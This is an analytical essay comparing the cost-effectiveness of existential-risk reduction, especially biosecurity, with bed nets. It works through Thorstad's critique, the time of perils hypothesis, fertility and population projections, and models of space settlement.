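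Thorstad splits the total risk per century, r, into a biological part, b, and a part from everything else. He keeps the other assumptions and adds up the expected life-years with and without the project. Cutting biological risk by 1% in every century adds 10^12 × 0.01b / [r × (r − 0.01b)] life-years. Cutting it by 1% in this century alone adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r.

The table gives the cost per life-year for each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models of biological risk. Its figures are calculated from Thorstad's formulas and differ in a few places from those printed in his working paper. For example, the top of the original range for the first model is $0.50 by the formula but $5 in the paper.

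| Model | Extinctions from disease expected per century | Original cost | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut in this century only | Total risk 1%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005–0.02 | $0.125–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 2 | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |
| 3 | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

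The rule that a cut is worth f × v explains the figures in the last two columns. If disease were the only threat, removing 1% of it for a century would be worth 1% of a century, or ten billion life-years, at $25 each. Disease is only part of the total risk, and the smaller its share, the more each life-year costs. In the best case of the first model, disease accounts for 2 of the 20 percentage points of risk, so each life-year costs ten times as much, or $250.

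Thorstad reads Millett and Snyder-Beattie as assuming that risk is cut in every century, and treats restricting the cut to this century as a further correction. But their formula multiplies the life-years at stake by the catastrophes expected in one century, and the $250 billion pays for one century of better health systems. The column for this century alone therefore matches their calculation more closely. On that reading, the lowest cost per life-year rises 2,000-fold, from 12.5 cents to $250, because the future at stake shrinks from 10,000 centuries to five.

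Their assumptions are hard to reconcile even if disease is the only danger. If disease has a 2% chance of ending humanity in each century, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is less than one in 10^87. A high risk now is compatible with a long future only if the risk later falls. Thorstad similarly argues in a footnote that modellers have to estimate the risk and the number of life-years together.

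At $250 to $1,000 per life-year, biosecurity costs about 5 to 20 times as much as bed nets, which cost $52. If the total risk is 1% per century, biosecurity is slightly better value than nets in the first model, but still costs at least 30 times as much per life-year in the other two. These results all rest on a single guess that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, which is among the least optimistic of the published figures. A project that removed a hundred times as much risk per dollar would cost a hundredth as much per life-year. At a total risk of 20%, it would be better value than nets in the first model but not in the other two.

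### If the danger passes

People who think the present risk is high rarely expect it to stay high forever. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any civilisation that develops powerful technology goes through a dangerous period and then either destroys itself or learns to control the technology. Following Sagan, philosophers call this idea the *time of perils* hypothesis.

In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, r_l. The safe period is worth V_safe = v × (1 − r_l) / r_l to anyone who reaches it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

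f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The first term covers the extra value during the perils and can't exceed one century's worth. The second term contains nearly everything else. The project prevents extinction this century with probability f × r, and humanity then has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to gain V_safe.

With r at 20%, a reduction is worth f × v multiplied by the following amounts:

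| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 270 | 30 | 1.0 |

Removing a tenth of this century's risk can be worth 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives the later risk for this result as 0.1%, but its table and formula both give 0.01%.) If the perils instead last 50 centuries, the reduction is worth about a tenth of a century, as in the model with constant risk.

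Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life would follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through Saturday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The biosecurity estimates return almost to their original values if the period of peril is short. In the best case of the first model, $250 billion removes a thousandth of the total risk this century. With two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.01%, that reduction is worth 1.6 centuries, and the cost per life-year falls from $250 to 16 cents, close to the original 12.5 cents. With ten centuries of peril, the cost is 93 cents.

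A higher estimate of present risk can also strengthen the case for reducing it, up to a point. The second term is largest when r equals 1 / N, so a relative reduction is worth most at a risk of 20% per century if the perils last five centuries, and at 5% if they last twenty. Estimates above these levels lower the value because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive until the perils end.

Ending the perils sooner would also be very valuable. If they last ten centuries and the risk is 0.01% per century afterwards, ending them one century sooner is worth about 268 centuries, almost exactly as much as removing all of this century's risk. A donor who believes in the time of perils therefore has reason to look for work that shortens it, such as building lasting institutions, as well as work that protects people until it ends.

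### Why would the risk fall?

People usually believe the present is dangerous because new technology has made destruction easier. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Believers in the time of perils therefore need a strong reason to expect risk to fall, since a drop from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom mentions that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

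*High risk, low reward* objects that none of them explains how these changes would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Unity, for instance, would lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either. It would represent about 25 times as many as the United States. Its incentive to prevent extinction would be stronger by roughly those factors. The risk might not fall in proportion to the incentive, but a factor of 2,000 would be surprising. Patience has a similar limit, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

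In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument that existential risk could fall as people become richer, which Thorstad considers among the best arguments of its kind. It extends the *environmental Kuznets curve*, the idea that pollution rises as a poor country grows and falls once it is rich. In Aschenbrenner's model, workers produce either consumer goods, which raise existential risk, or safety, which lowers it. As people become richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable. A society that allocates its workers optimally will therefore move workers from consumer goods to safety. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

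One weakness of this model is that consumption drives the risk, while most people who estimate a high risk are worried about technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. A society can't necessarily make those safe by hiring more people, and safety research can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. The model also describes what a society ought to do, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that real societies may not choose the best division. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would like the others to pay for it, and politicians face elections long before most of the benefits arrive.

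Other people hope that space settlement will end the perils, but settling nearby planets would mainly protect against natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with about one in six for total existential risk. Settlements on Mars would do little to reduce the other risks, since passengers could carry an engineered disease and a hostile AI system could follow them. Settlements light-years apart would have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. By then, the perils would have lasted too long for the hypothesis to support a high value for risk reduction.

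Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other danger. He says the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. The omission is large because this is why many people expect the risk to fall. His objections weaken the three arguments he considers, but they don't show that the risk will stay high.

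### Twenty possible futures

A model with two levels of risk and a constant value is still crude. Muñoz Morán works in years instead of centuries and combines four paths for risk with five for value. The risk can stay constant, fall after one time of perils, rise and fall through two such periods (*great filters*), or decline exponentially towards a low level. The value of a year can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically with time, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

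The results below are for a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The unit is the value of the year 2023, or 6.8 billion QALYs.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
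| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The lowest figure is worth 3.4 million QALYs, as much good as bed nets do for about $180 million. A donor who expects constant risk and constant value should therefore pay up to that amount for the project. With a time of perils and the same constant value, the limit rises to about $3.2 billion. With cubic growth as well, it is six million times higher still.

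Growth matters much more when the risk falls over time. Under constant risk, moving from constant to cubic growth multiplies the result by only about 700, because humanity is unlikely to survive until the most valuable years. Logistic growth still gives a high result under constant risk, because its steep rise comes early. A second great filter lowers the results by only about a fifth, which hardly affects the ranking of causes.

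### How long does the protection last?

Muñoz Morán calls how long a project lowers the risk its *persistence*. A law might last five years, until a new government repeals it, whereas a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. One of his examples assumes an annual risk of 0.22% for a century, which adds up to 20%, then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of the present world, because it lowers the risk by about 0.56 percentage points in total and the future it protects has an expected value of about 5,100 years.

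Additional years of protection become less valuable as they get further away. These are the results for a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, if the value of each year stays constant:

| Persistence | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 0.0018 |
| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 |

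The benefit is nearly proportional to persistence up to 50 years in both columns. Beyond that, it grows more slowly under constant risk because humanity is increasingly likely to have died out before the later years of protection. In the time of perils, growth slows even more sharply because most of the danger has passed, leaving less risk for a project to remove.

Muñoz Morán doubts that persistence will often exceed 50 years. Political and technical changes weaken an effect over time, and few projects lower the risk greatly for long. Somebody else might also have done the same thing later. Suppose a donor pays for ten years of protection starting in year 1, and another donor would otherwise have paid for ten years starting in year 5. If the second donor now does something unrelated, the first has added protection in years 1 to 4 but removed it in years 11 to 14. The only gain is then that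 protection came earlier, which is valuable if the early years are more dangerous.

A risk reduction that lasts 50 years instead of five is worth about ten times as much. Donors can influence how long a reduction lasts, but a tenfold difference is small compared with the variation across the twenty futures, where the value ranges over eight orders of magnitude.

### When is the total infinite?

If humanity could last for ever, the expected value of the future might be infinite, and then nobody could compare two projects by subtracting one total from another. Muñoz Morán shows that the total is finite if each year's expected contribution eventually becomes smaller than the previous year's by at least a fixed proportion. This happens when the annual risk settles at some level above zero and the growth rate of value falls towards zero. The growth rate does so under constant, linear, quadratic,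 cubic and logistic growth, so all twenty totals are finite.

Steady exponential growth can violate the condition. If value grew by 2.1% a year without limit, the total would be infinite at any constant risk below about 2.06% a year, which is an 87% chance of extinction per century. Such growth seems implausible. Thorstad calculates that at that rate, income per person would rise from $12,000 to more than $10^100 within 110 centuries.

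The other way to break the condition is for the risk to fall towards zero, which is much easier to believe. Readers of the report's online version, published by Rethink Priorities, pointed out that this never happens in its time of perils scenario. The risk stops falling at 0.01% a year, roughly 1% per century, which leaves a chance of about 10^−43 of surviving another million years and in effect rules out a long-lived technological civilisation. One reader mentioned Carl Shulman's guess that the long-run risk might be one in a million per century. In Thorstad's formula, with two centuries of peril, a reduction would then be worth 160,000 × f × v.

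Another reader suggested treating the risk as constant but unknown. Suppose every level from 0% to 100% per century is equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is then one in two. If humanity survives, the higher levels become less plausible, so the chance falls to one in three in the second century and, if humanity survives again, one in four in the third. The chance of surviving at least n centuries is 1 / (n + 1). The sum of these chances over all centuries grows without limit, so the expected length of the future is infinite, even though the starting risk is 50%. Few people believe exactly this, but it shows how much the expected length of the future depends on allowing that the long-run risk might be very low.

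Based on the first table, a one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes 0.055 to the average, over a hundred times as much as certainty of constant risk and constant value would. This seems to contradict Rethink Priorities' conclusion that a minuscule credence in one scenario won't overshadow the rest because all the totals are finite.

### A modest chance of safety

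Uncertainty about later risk therefore tends to favour existential risk reduction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, compares two estimates of the annual risk of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. For a donor who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the expected future is 5,500 years, the average of the 1,000 and 10,000 years that the two estimates imply. Averaging the risks first, to 0.055%, would understate it at about 1,800 years. The lower estimate counts for more because most of the expected years come from the case where it is true. The critique also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

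Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, turns this into a direct reply. The blogger supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk of extinction. If such a state is possible, and a project prevents one catastrophe, there is only a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these lower the value of the project by a factor of 100, compared with a world where preventing the catastrophe guaranteed safety. (The second 10% is itself rather pessimistic. At a risk of 20% per century, it corresponds to about ten more centuries of peril.)

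Thorstad argues that the time of perils is poorly supported, but the reply exposes a gap in his case, because even an unlikely hypothesis can dominate a risk-neutral donor's estimate. Two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01% per century would make a reduction worth 1,600 × f × v. A donor who gives this scenario a 1% probability should value the reduction at about 17 × f × v, and the scenario dominates the estimate unless its probability is below about one in 1,600. Doubts about wisdom, economic growth and Mars don't seem strong enough to justify a probability that low, especially with the argument from AI left unanswered.

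Whether dividing the value by 100 matters depends on the initial estimate. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable case, it raises the cost per life-year from 12.5 cents to $12.50, which is still about four times better than bed nets. At the other end of their first model, the cost rises from 50 cents to $50, about the same as bed nets. In their third model, the cost is at least $1,800, and bed nets are clearly better. Bentham's Bulldog starts from a far larger value, a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 happy people. Even cutting risk by one in 10^20 then adds 10^28 expected lives, so dividing by 100 makes no practical difference. The reply therefore succeeds easily if the calculation should include such populations. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, it succeeds only in some cases.

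A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepted that the reply might work but thought it changed the argument. The original argument was simply that dangerous technology could prevent a great many future lives, so people should make it less dangerous. The new one also requires that some technology, if used well, can reduce every other risk to almost nothing, and that there is at least a small chance of an enormous population afterwards. The commenter expected these additions to put off many people, including funders, and especially anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence. The commenter also complained that hardly any serious calculation of the value of such work accounts for these complications.

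Each additional premise multiplies the expected value by its probability, which doesn't defeat the argument but does change what a donor has to believe. Someone who funds asteroid detection or pandemic preparedness because the danger is obvious may have no opinion about whether humanity can become almost immune to extinction. If that person also expects the risk to stay near 20% per century, the case for those projects rests mainly on the next few hundred years. A donor who claims much more value than that needs a probability for reaching safety, and the two 10% figures in the reply are illustrations unsupported by evidence.

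## How many future people do the models assume, and does saving lives today change that number?

Even someone who is sure that humanity will reach safety has to estimate how many people will live afterwards. The largest figures come from multiplying the number of people a place could support (its *carrying capacity*) by how long humanity could live there. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this calculation to three possible futures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

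| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Solar system | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 |

The figure for Earth already accounts for the chance that humanity ends early. Ten billion lives per century for a billion years would be 10^17 lives, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper multiplies this by a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long, which gives 10^14 lives. At 100 years per life, that equals the 10^16 life-years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula.

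Greaves and MacAskill estimate about 10^24 expected lives for the future as a whole. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the Milky Way future would alone produce that number, so the estimate is a poor prediction of how many people will actually live. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry distinguishes the number of people who could exist from the expected number who will, and notes that Bostrom's figures for space measure how many could exist. Bostrom tried to be cautious by assuming only a billion lives per century for each star system, which is fewer than almost any estimate of what Earth can support. His figures could still overestimate the future population if people never fill that capacity.

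Thorstad considers this the third mistake in the field's calculations. Engineers can estimate how many people a region could hold, but how many will live there depends on how many children people want.

### Births still to come

A population holds steady if women have about 2.05 children on average. The figure is slightly above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate what would happen if the whole world settled below that level. They follow the United Nations' central projection to 2100, then assume fertility in every country converges over a few decades to a rate already common somewhere. Their model tracks each year's babies as they grow up, have children and die.

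| Children per woman | Where this is normal now | Births still to come | Year when annual births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | about 35 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | about 26 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | about 21 billion | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | about 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | about 20 billion | 2270 |

(The third column follows from the share of all human lives that Geruso and Spears expect to lie in the future, given about 120 billion births so far.)

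The totals are similar because, when each generation is smaller than the last, the early generations contain most of the people. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 80% as large as the one before. Together, the generations come to 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five times the first, however long the decline lasts. At 140 million births a year, a 30-year generation has about 4 billion people, so the total is roughly 20 billion. The projection is somewhat higher because world fertility has not yet fallen to 1.66.

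On these numbers, the long-run value of preventing extinction is close to Duffy's estimate for the next few generations. If 26 billion more people live for 80 years each, and people alive today have about 250 billion years left in total, extinction would eliminate about 2.3 trillion life-years. That is twice the figure in Duffy's model and less than 1/4,000 of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10^16. Reducing extinction risk would break even with bed nets if $1 billion lowered the risk by about 0.08 basis points.

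But the projection assumes that fertility stays low, and an expected value has to include the chance that it doesn't. Geruso and Spears cite a statistical forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance of a reversal. If one reversal in a hundred led to a population of ten billion for a million years, that one-in-a-thousand possibility would add 10 trillion life-years to the expected total, over four times as many as the projection itself. So low fertility greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction only for a donor who is almost certain that fertility will stay low.

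### Will fertility stay low?

The best evidence that birth rates will stay low comes from countries with good records. Geruso and Spears count 27 where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in any generation born since 1950. The average has not risen above two again in any of them. They also point out that population forecasts have been accurate. The United Nations' 1990 projection for 2025 looks likely to be off by only 3.6%.

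That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most of the people who would be alive in 2025, or their parents, had already been born in 1990. The parents of the people who would be alive in 2300 have not been born yet.

A common objection is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will make up a growing share of humanity until world population rises again. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many of their children leave the group. In populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences between groups raise the average by only about 4%, which would lift an average of 1.66 children per woman to 1.73. They also cite simulations in which a high-fertility group takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

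This reply is good for the next few centuries but much weaker for the next million years. A group of a million people who kept having 2.5 children per woman would number a billion in roughly 1,100 years. Most such groups will probably start having fewer children long before then, but one group that didn't would be enough to produce this growth.

Thorstad argues that technology has already made children easier to raise, in reply to people who expect it to do so in future. Fertility kept falling as washing machines and disposable nappies spread and working hours nearly halved in many countries. Artificial wombs and robot nannies would be a bigger change. Geruso and Spears don't rule them out, but they doubt anyone should be confident of having them within 300 years, as the number of scientists and engineers shrinks.

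This problem wouldn't apply to digital minds, because their numbers needn't depend on anyone's wish to become a parent. Thorstad thinks a digital population designed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill the space available. Someone who wants the largest possible population might therefore care more about the safety of digital minds than about human safety. Thorstad leaves readers to judge that implication.

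Spears and Geruso developed their argument into a book, *After the Spike*, in 2025. In an interview with *Life & Letters* (2025), a University of Texas magazine, they describe the danger as too few people rather than too many. A reviewer for *Reason* magazine found the case "somewhat persuasive". Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that the book dismisses the possibility that future generations will come to want different things. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, had earlier objected to the chapter's chart of births, which climbs steeply and then collapses. He wrote that almost any continuation of the chart would look wild, but that the chapter's seemed especially so.

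Thorstad points out that if fertility stays low, raising it might do more good than preventing extinction. If only 25 billion more births are expected, extinction would prevent those births, but a recovery in fertility could add far more. Nobody knows how to bring about such a recovery, though. Sweden and Denmark spend twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States does, yet all three countries had the same fertility rate, 1.70, in 2019. Geruso and Spears conclude that the next step is basic research into why fertility is falling.

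### If people settle space

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes that people do fill the available space, then asks how long the benefit of a project would have to last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health work such as vitamin A supplements, which would save 333 lives at $3,000 each, a gain of about 10,000 QALYs. The other lowers existential risk over the next thousand years.

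He starts with a deliberately low estimate of how much the money improves the chance of survival. If all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, it could surely raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in about 10^16 hours over that time. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so he assumes it raises the chance by two trillionths of that percentage point, which gives d = 2 × 10^−14.

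The model assumes that the gain starts to count in a thousand years, when people begin to settle other stars. They spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Earth yields 6 billion QALYs a year, and each settled star yields 300 million.

In any year, something may wipe out the difference that the project made. Humanity could die out after all. If it had already died out, another species could evolve and take its place, in which case the earlier extinction would no longer matter. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a constant yearly chance, r. The expected benefit is then

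d × the sum over all years t of [E + v × n(t)] × e^(−r × t)

Here E is the yearly value of Earth, v that of a settled star, n(t) the number of stars settled by year t, and e^(−r × t) the chance that nothing has yet wiped out the gain. As long as most of the value arises inside the Milky Way, the result is approximately

**d × (E / r + 8π × g × v × s³ / r⁴)**

where g is the number of stars per cubic light-year (0.000022) and s is the speed of settlement as a fraction of the speed of light. The second term dominates when r is small, and halving r multiplies it by 16. The existential risk project beats the health project if r is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century.

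Thorstad thinks Tarsney's model assumes that space settlement spreads too fast. People who arrive on an empty planet have plenty of room and little reason to leave. If they need a thousand years to fill it, and the next star is five light-years away, settlement advances at only 0.005 times the speed of light, one-twentieth of the speed Tarsney assumes. The limit on r is proportional to s^(3/4), where s is the settlement speed, so it falls by a factor of about nine, to 0.0000145.

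The table shows how many QALYs the existential risk project yields at each speed, and how many it yields if people never leave Earth. The middle column applies Tarsney's equation to Thorstad's speed. The health project yields 10,000 QALYs in every case.

| Yearly chance of losing the gain | Chance per century | 0.1 of light speed | 0.005 of light speed | Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 3.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
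| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 332 million | 41,000 | 12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 474 billion | 415 million | 120 |

If people never leave Earth, the yearly chance has to be below about 0.000000012 for the existential risk project to be the better choice. Tarsney considers that extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

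Thorstad's account of why people move is sensible for the average settler, but the most restless settlers determine how fast the frontier advances. A few groups that move on before their planet is full could make it advance much faster. But his estimate of the speed errs on the high side in treating every star as a place to live.

The dispute over speed matters less if money removes more risk than Tarsney assumes. His d amounts to 0.0000002 basis points per $1 billion, one forty-thousandth of the rate in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's best case. Their rate is the lowest of the published guesses compared earlier. If $1 million bought risk reduction at that rate, and the whole gain lasted until settlement began, the limit on r would be about 0.002 a year (roughly 18% per century) with Tarsney's speed and 0.0005 a year (roughly 5% per century) with Thorstad's. Even with slow settlement, the project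 would then come out ahead at risk levels well above Tarsney's original limit.

### Do the benefits of saving a life fade?

Tarsney counts the benefits of the existential risk project for up to 100 trillion years, but those of the vitamin A supplements for only a lifetime. Most models limit the benefits of health work in this way. Thorstad does too, though he calls it a strong concession to advocates of existential risk reduction, because better health contributes to economic growth.

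People saved from malaria also have children and grandchildren. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use three standard population models to examine whether the world's population stays larger as a result.

The long-run argument for putting extinction first is that survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild. For this reason, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the deaths of the last 1% of people would make a larger difference than those of the other 99%. One criticism is that this assumes the population eventually returns to the level it would have reached without the catastrophe. If it doesn't, a smaller catastrophe also does permanent damage.

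Alexandrie and Eden compare the damage with a *long-term value ratio*:

**share of all present and future lives lost / share of people alive today who die**

The ratio is the share of future people lost divided by the share of present people killed. In an extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a disaster that kills 20% of people and leaves the population permanently 20% smaller. If the population instead recovers within a few centuries and humanity lasts a million years, the ratio is close to zero. If the initial loss of 20% grows to 30%, the ratio is 1.5.

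Alexandrie and Eden assume that a dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever risk a donor spends it on, so the ratio also measures cost-effectiveness. They call this cost-effectiveness "undiscounted" because it counts future lives as much as present ones.

### Three models of fertility

If half of humanity died but farms, factories and machines survived, each remaining worker would have twice as much land and equipment, so wages would rise. The three models differ in how parents respond.

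| Model | What decides family size | Long-term value ratio of a catastrophe that kills people but spares capital |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Norms about the ideal family | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Parents' choice between consumption and children | Below 1 if under 13% of people die; above 1 for larger losses, with a peak near 35% |
| Malthusian | Limited natural resources | Close to 0 |

If social norms determine how many children people have, higher wages don't lead the survivors to have larger families. The population stays at half the size it would otherwise have been until the norms change.

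The Barro-Becker model is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. In the model, higher wages let parents afford more children but also increase the pay they lose for each hour spent on childcare. Alexandrie and Eden use common values for the model's inputs, including the assumption that a child takes up 16% of a parent's working time. With these values, the population partly recovers from small losses, while losses above 13% grow over time. They warn against drawing any firm conclusion from these results, because both the model and its inputs are uncertain.

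In the Malthusian model, a fixed supply of natural resources such as land limits the population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more resources, so people have larger families and the population grows back to its old limit. Only this model supports Parfit's argument, and economists generally consider it a poor description of modern life, because fertility has fallen as people have become richer.

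The results change if a catastrophe destroys capital as well. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories and equipment. Each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages stay the same. In the Barro-Becker model, people then have the same number of children as they would have had without the war, and the population stays 50% smaller permanently. On this view, a war can do more lasting damage than a pandemic with the same death toll, though a large enough pandemic could also do more. (The calculation leaves out the effect of a smaller population on the pace of invention, which would presumably make both worse.)

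### Bed nets with a share of the world's capital

The same reasoning applies to saving lives. In the Barro-Becker model, an extra person has a lasting effect if the capital stock grows in proportion, so Alexandrie and Eden imagine a charity that hands out bed nets and also invests in the places where it saves people. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000. World income per person is about $12,000 a year, and a third of that, $4,000, comes from capital. If capital earns 10% a year before wear and tear, the capital stock is about $40,000 per person. Saving a life and adding that much capital therefore costs about $45,000.

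At that price, $100 saves 0.0022 of a life. This is a tiny fraction of the world's 8 billion people, but if the fraction is permanent, it also applies to everyone who comes later:

0.0022 / (8 × 10^9) × 10^24 = 2.75 × 10^11 lives

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on biosecurity saves 200 million lives. On that estimate, bed nets are over 1,000 times more cost-effective than biosecurity in the model that includes capital, although Alexandrie and Eden stress that nobody should take the figure literally.

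Nets with capital come out ahead of biosecurity mostly because the estimate of how much biosecurity spending lowers extinction risk is low. Both sides of the comparison include the same 10^24 future lives, so the size of the future cancels out. Spending $1 billion on nets with capital saves about 22,000 people, or 0.00028% of humanity. If the effect is permanent, this is worth as much as lowering extinction risk by 0.028 basis points. The biosecurity estimate implies a reduction of only 0.00002 basis points per $1 billion. At Habryka's rate of 1 basis point per $1 billion, spending on preventing extinction would be 36 times as good as spending on nets with capital.

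If norms alone decide family size, bed nets can increase the future population without the capital. Nets save 200,000 people per $1 billion, which is equivalent to reducing existential risk by 0.25 basis points. A project at Habryka's rate would then be only four times as good as bed nets, and one that removes 10 basis points for the same money, the top of Clatterbuck's reported range, would be 40 times as good. These ratios are the same whether the future contains a trillion people or 10^24. They are somewhat too favourable to nets if parents who lose a child often have another, because saving a child then adds less than one person to the population.

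### When preventing extinction regains its lead

These calculations combine two ideas that don't fit together well. An estimate like 10^24 assumes that people, or digital minds, multiply until they use most of the resources within reach. But once resources limit the population, the Malthusian model applies, so saving someone today would not make the galaxy's population any larger in a million years. Other people's descendants would have filled the same space.

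Alexandrie and Eden accept that the standard argument regains much of its strength if resource limits return. They say this might happen if evolution favours people who want large families, as in the dispute over high-fertility groups, or if AI makes machine labour and capital grow rapidly for a long time, until energy or land runs short. Their challenge is strongest if fertility stays low, or if other risks will probably end humanity before it reaches any limit.

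They add in a footnote that the Malthusian futures may dominate the expected value even if they are unlikely, because some of them contain by far the most people. Suppose a donor assigns a 99% chance to a future with 25 billion more births, in which saving a life has permanent effects, and a 1% chance to a future with 10^24 lives, in which only resources limit the population. Nearly all the expected lives are in the second future, where bed nets make no lasting difference but preventing extinction does. So for a risk-neutral donor, the three models reduce existential risk work's advantage only if the very large futures are close to impossible, or if some of those futures also preserve the effects of saving lives today.

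Even in a Malthusian world, work other than preventing extinction may have permanent effects. If farmland limits the population, protecting farmland from permanent destruction has a ratio of 1. If the limit is the number of galaxies that people can reach, faster settlement helps, because the expansion of the universe carries about 0.00000002% of those galaxies out of range every year. Starting a year earlier is therefore worth about as much as removing two-millionths of a basis point of extinction risk, which is why earlier studies generally favoured safety over speed.

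### Indirect effects on existential risk

Health work could also have lasting effects by changing existential risk. Geruso and Spears give the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people there are. At equal incomes, a tax of 0.1% on ten billion people raises twice as much as a tax of 50% on ten million, so a larger population is more likely to survive. Saving lives now could therefore slightly lower the risk of extinction if it makes the population larger when the asteroid comes.

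Even a very small effect of this kind limits how much better one cause can be than another. Suppose $1 billion spent on existential risk removes d of the risk, while the same sum spent on health saves h life-years directly and removes e of the risk as a side effect. With V life-years at stake, the ratio between the two is

**(d × V) / (h + e × V)**

If saving lives today has no effect on existential risk, the value of a risk-reduction project relative to bed nets grows without limit as the assumed future gets larger. If the nets also reduce the risk, this ratio can't exceed the project's risk reduction divided by the nets' risk reduction. Suppose a project reduces existential risk by 1 basis point (0.01 percentage points), bed nets save 19.1 million life-years, and 10^16 future life-years are at stake. The project is about 52,000 times as good as the nets if the nets have no effect on the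 risk, but only about 980 times as good if they reduce it by a thousandth of a basis point. With that effect included, the ratio stays below 1,000 however large the future is.

A thousandth of a basis point may overstate how much the nets reduce existential risk. The 200,000 people they save are 0.0025% of the world's population. If existential risk is 10%, and a 1% increase in population lowers that risk by 0.01% of its value, then the nets lower it by 0.00025 basis points and the ratio can't exceed 4,000.

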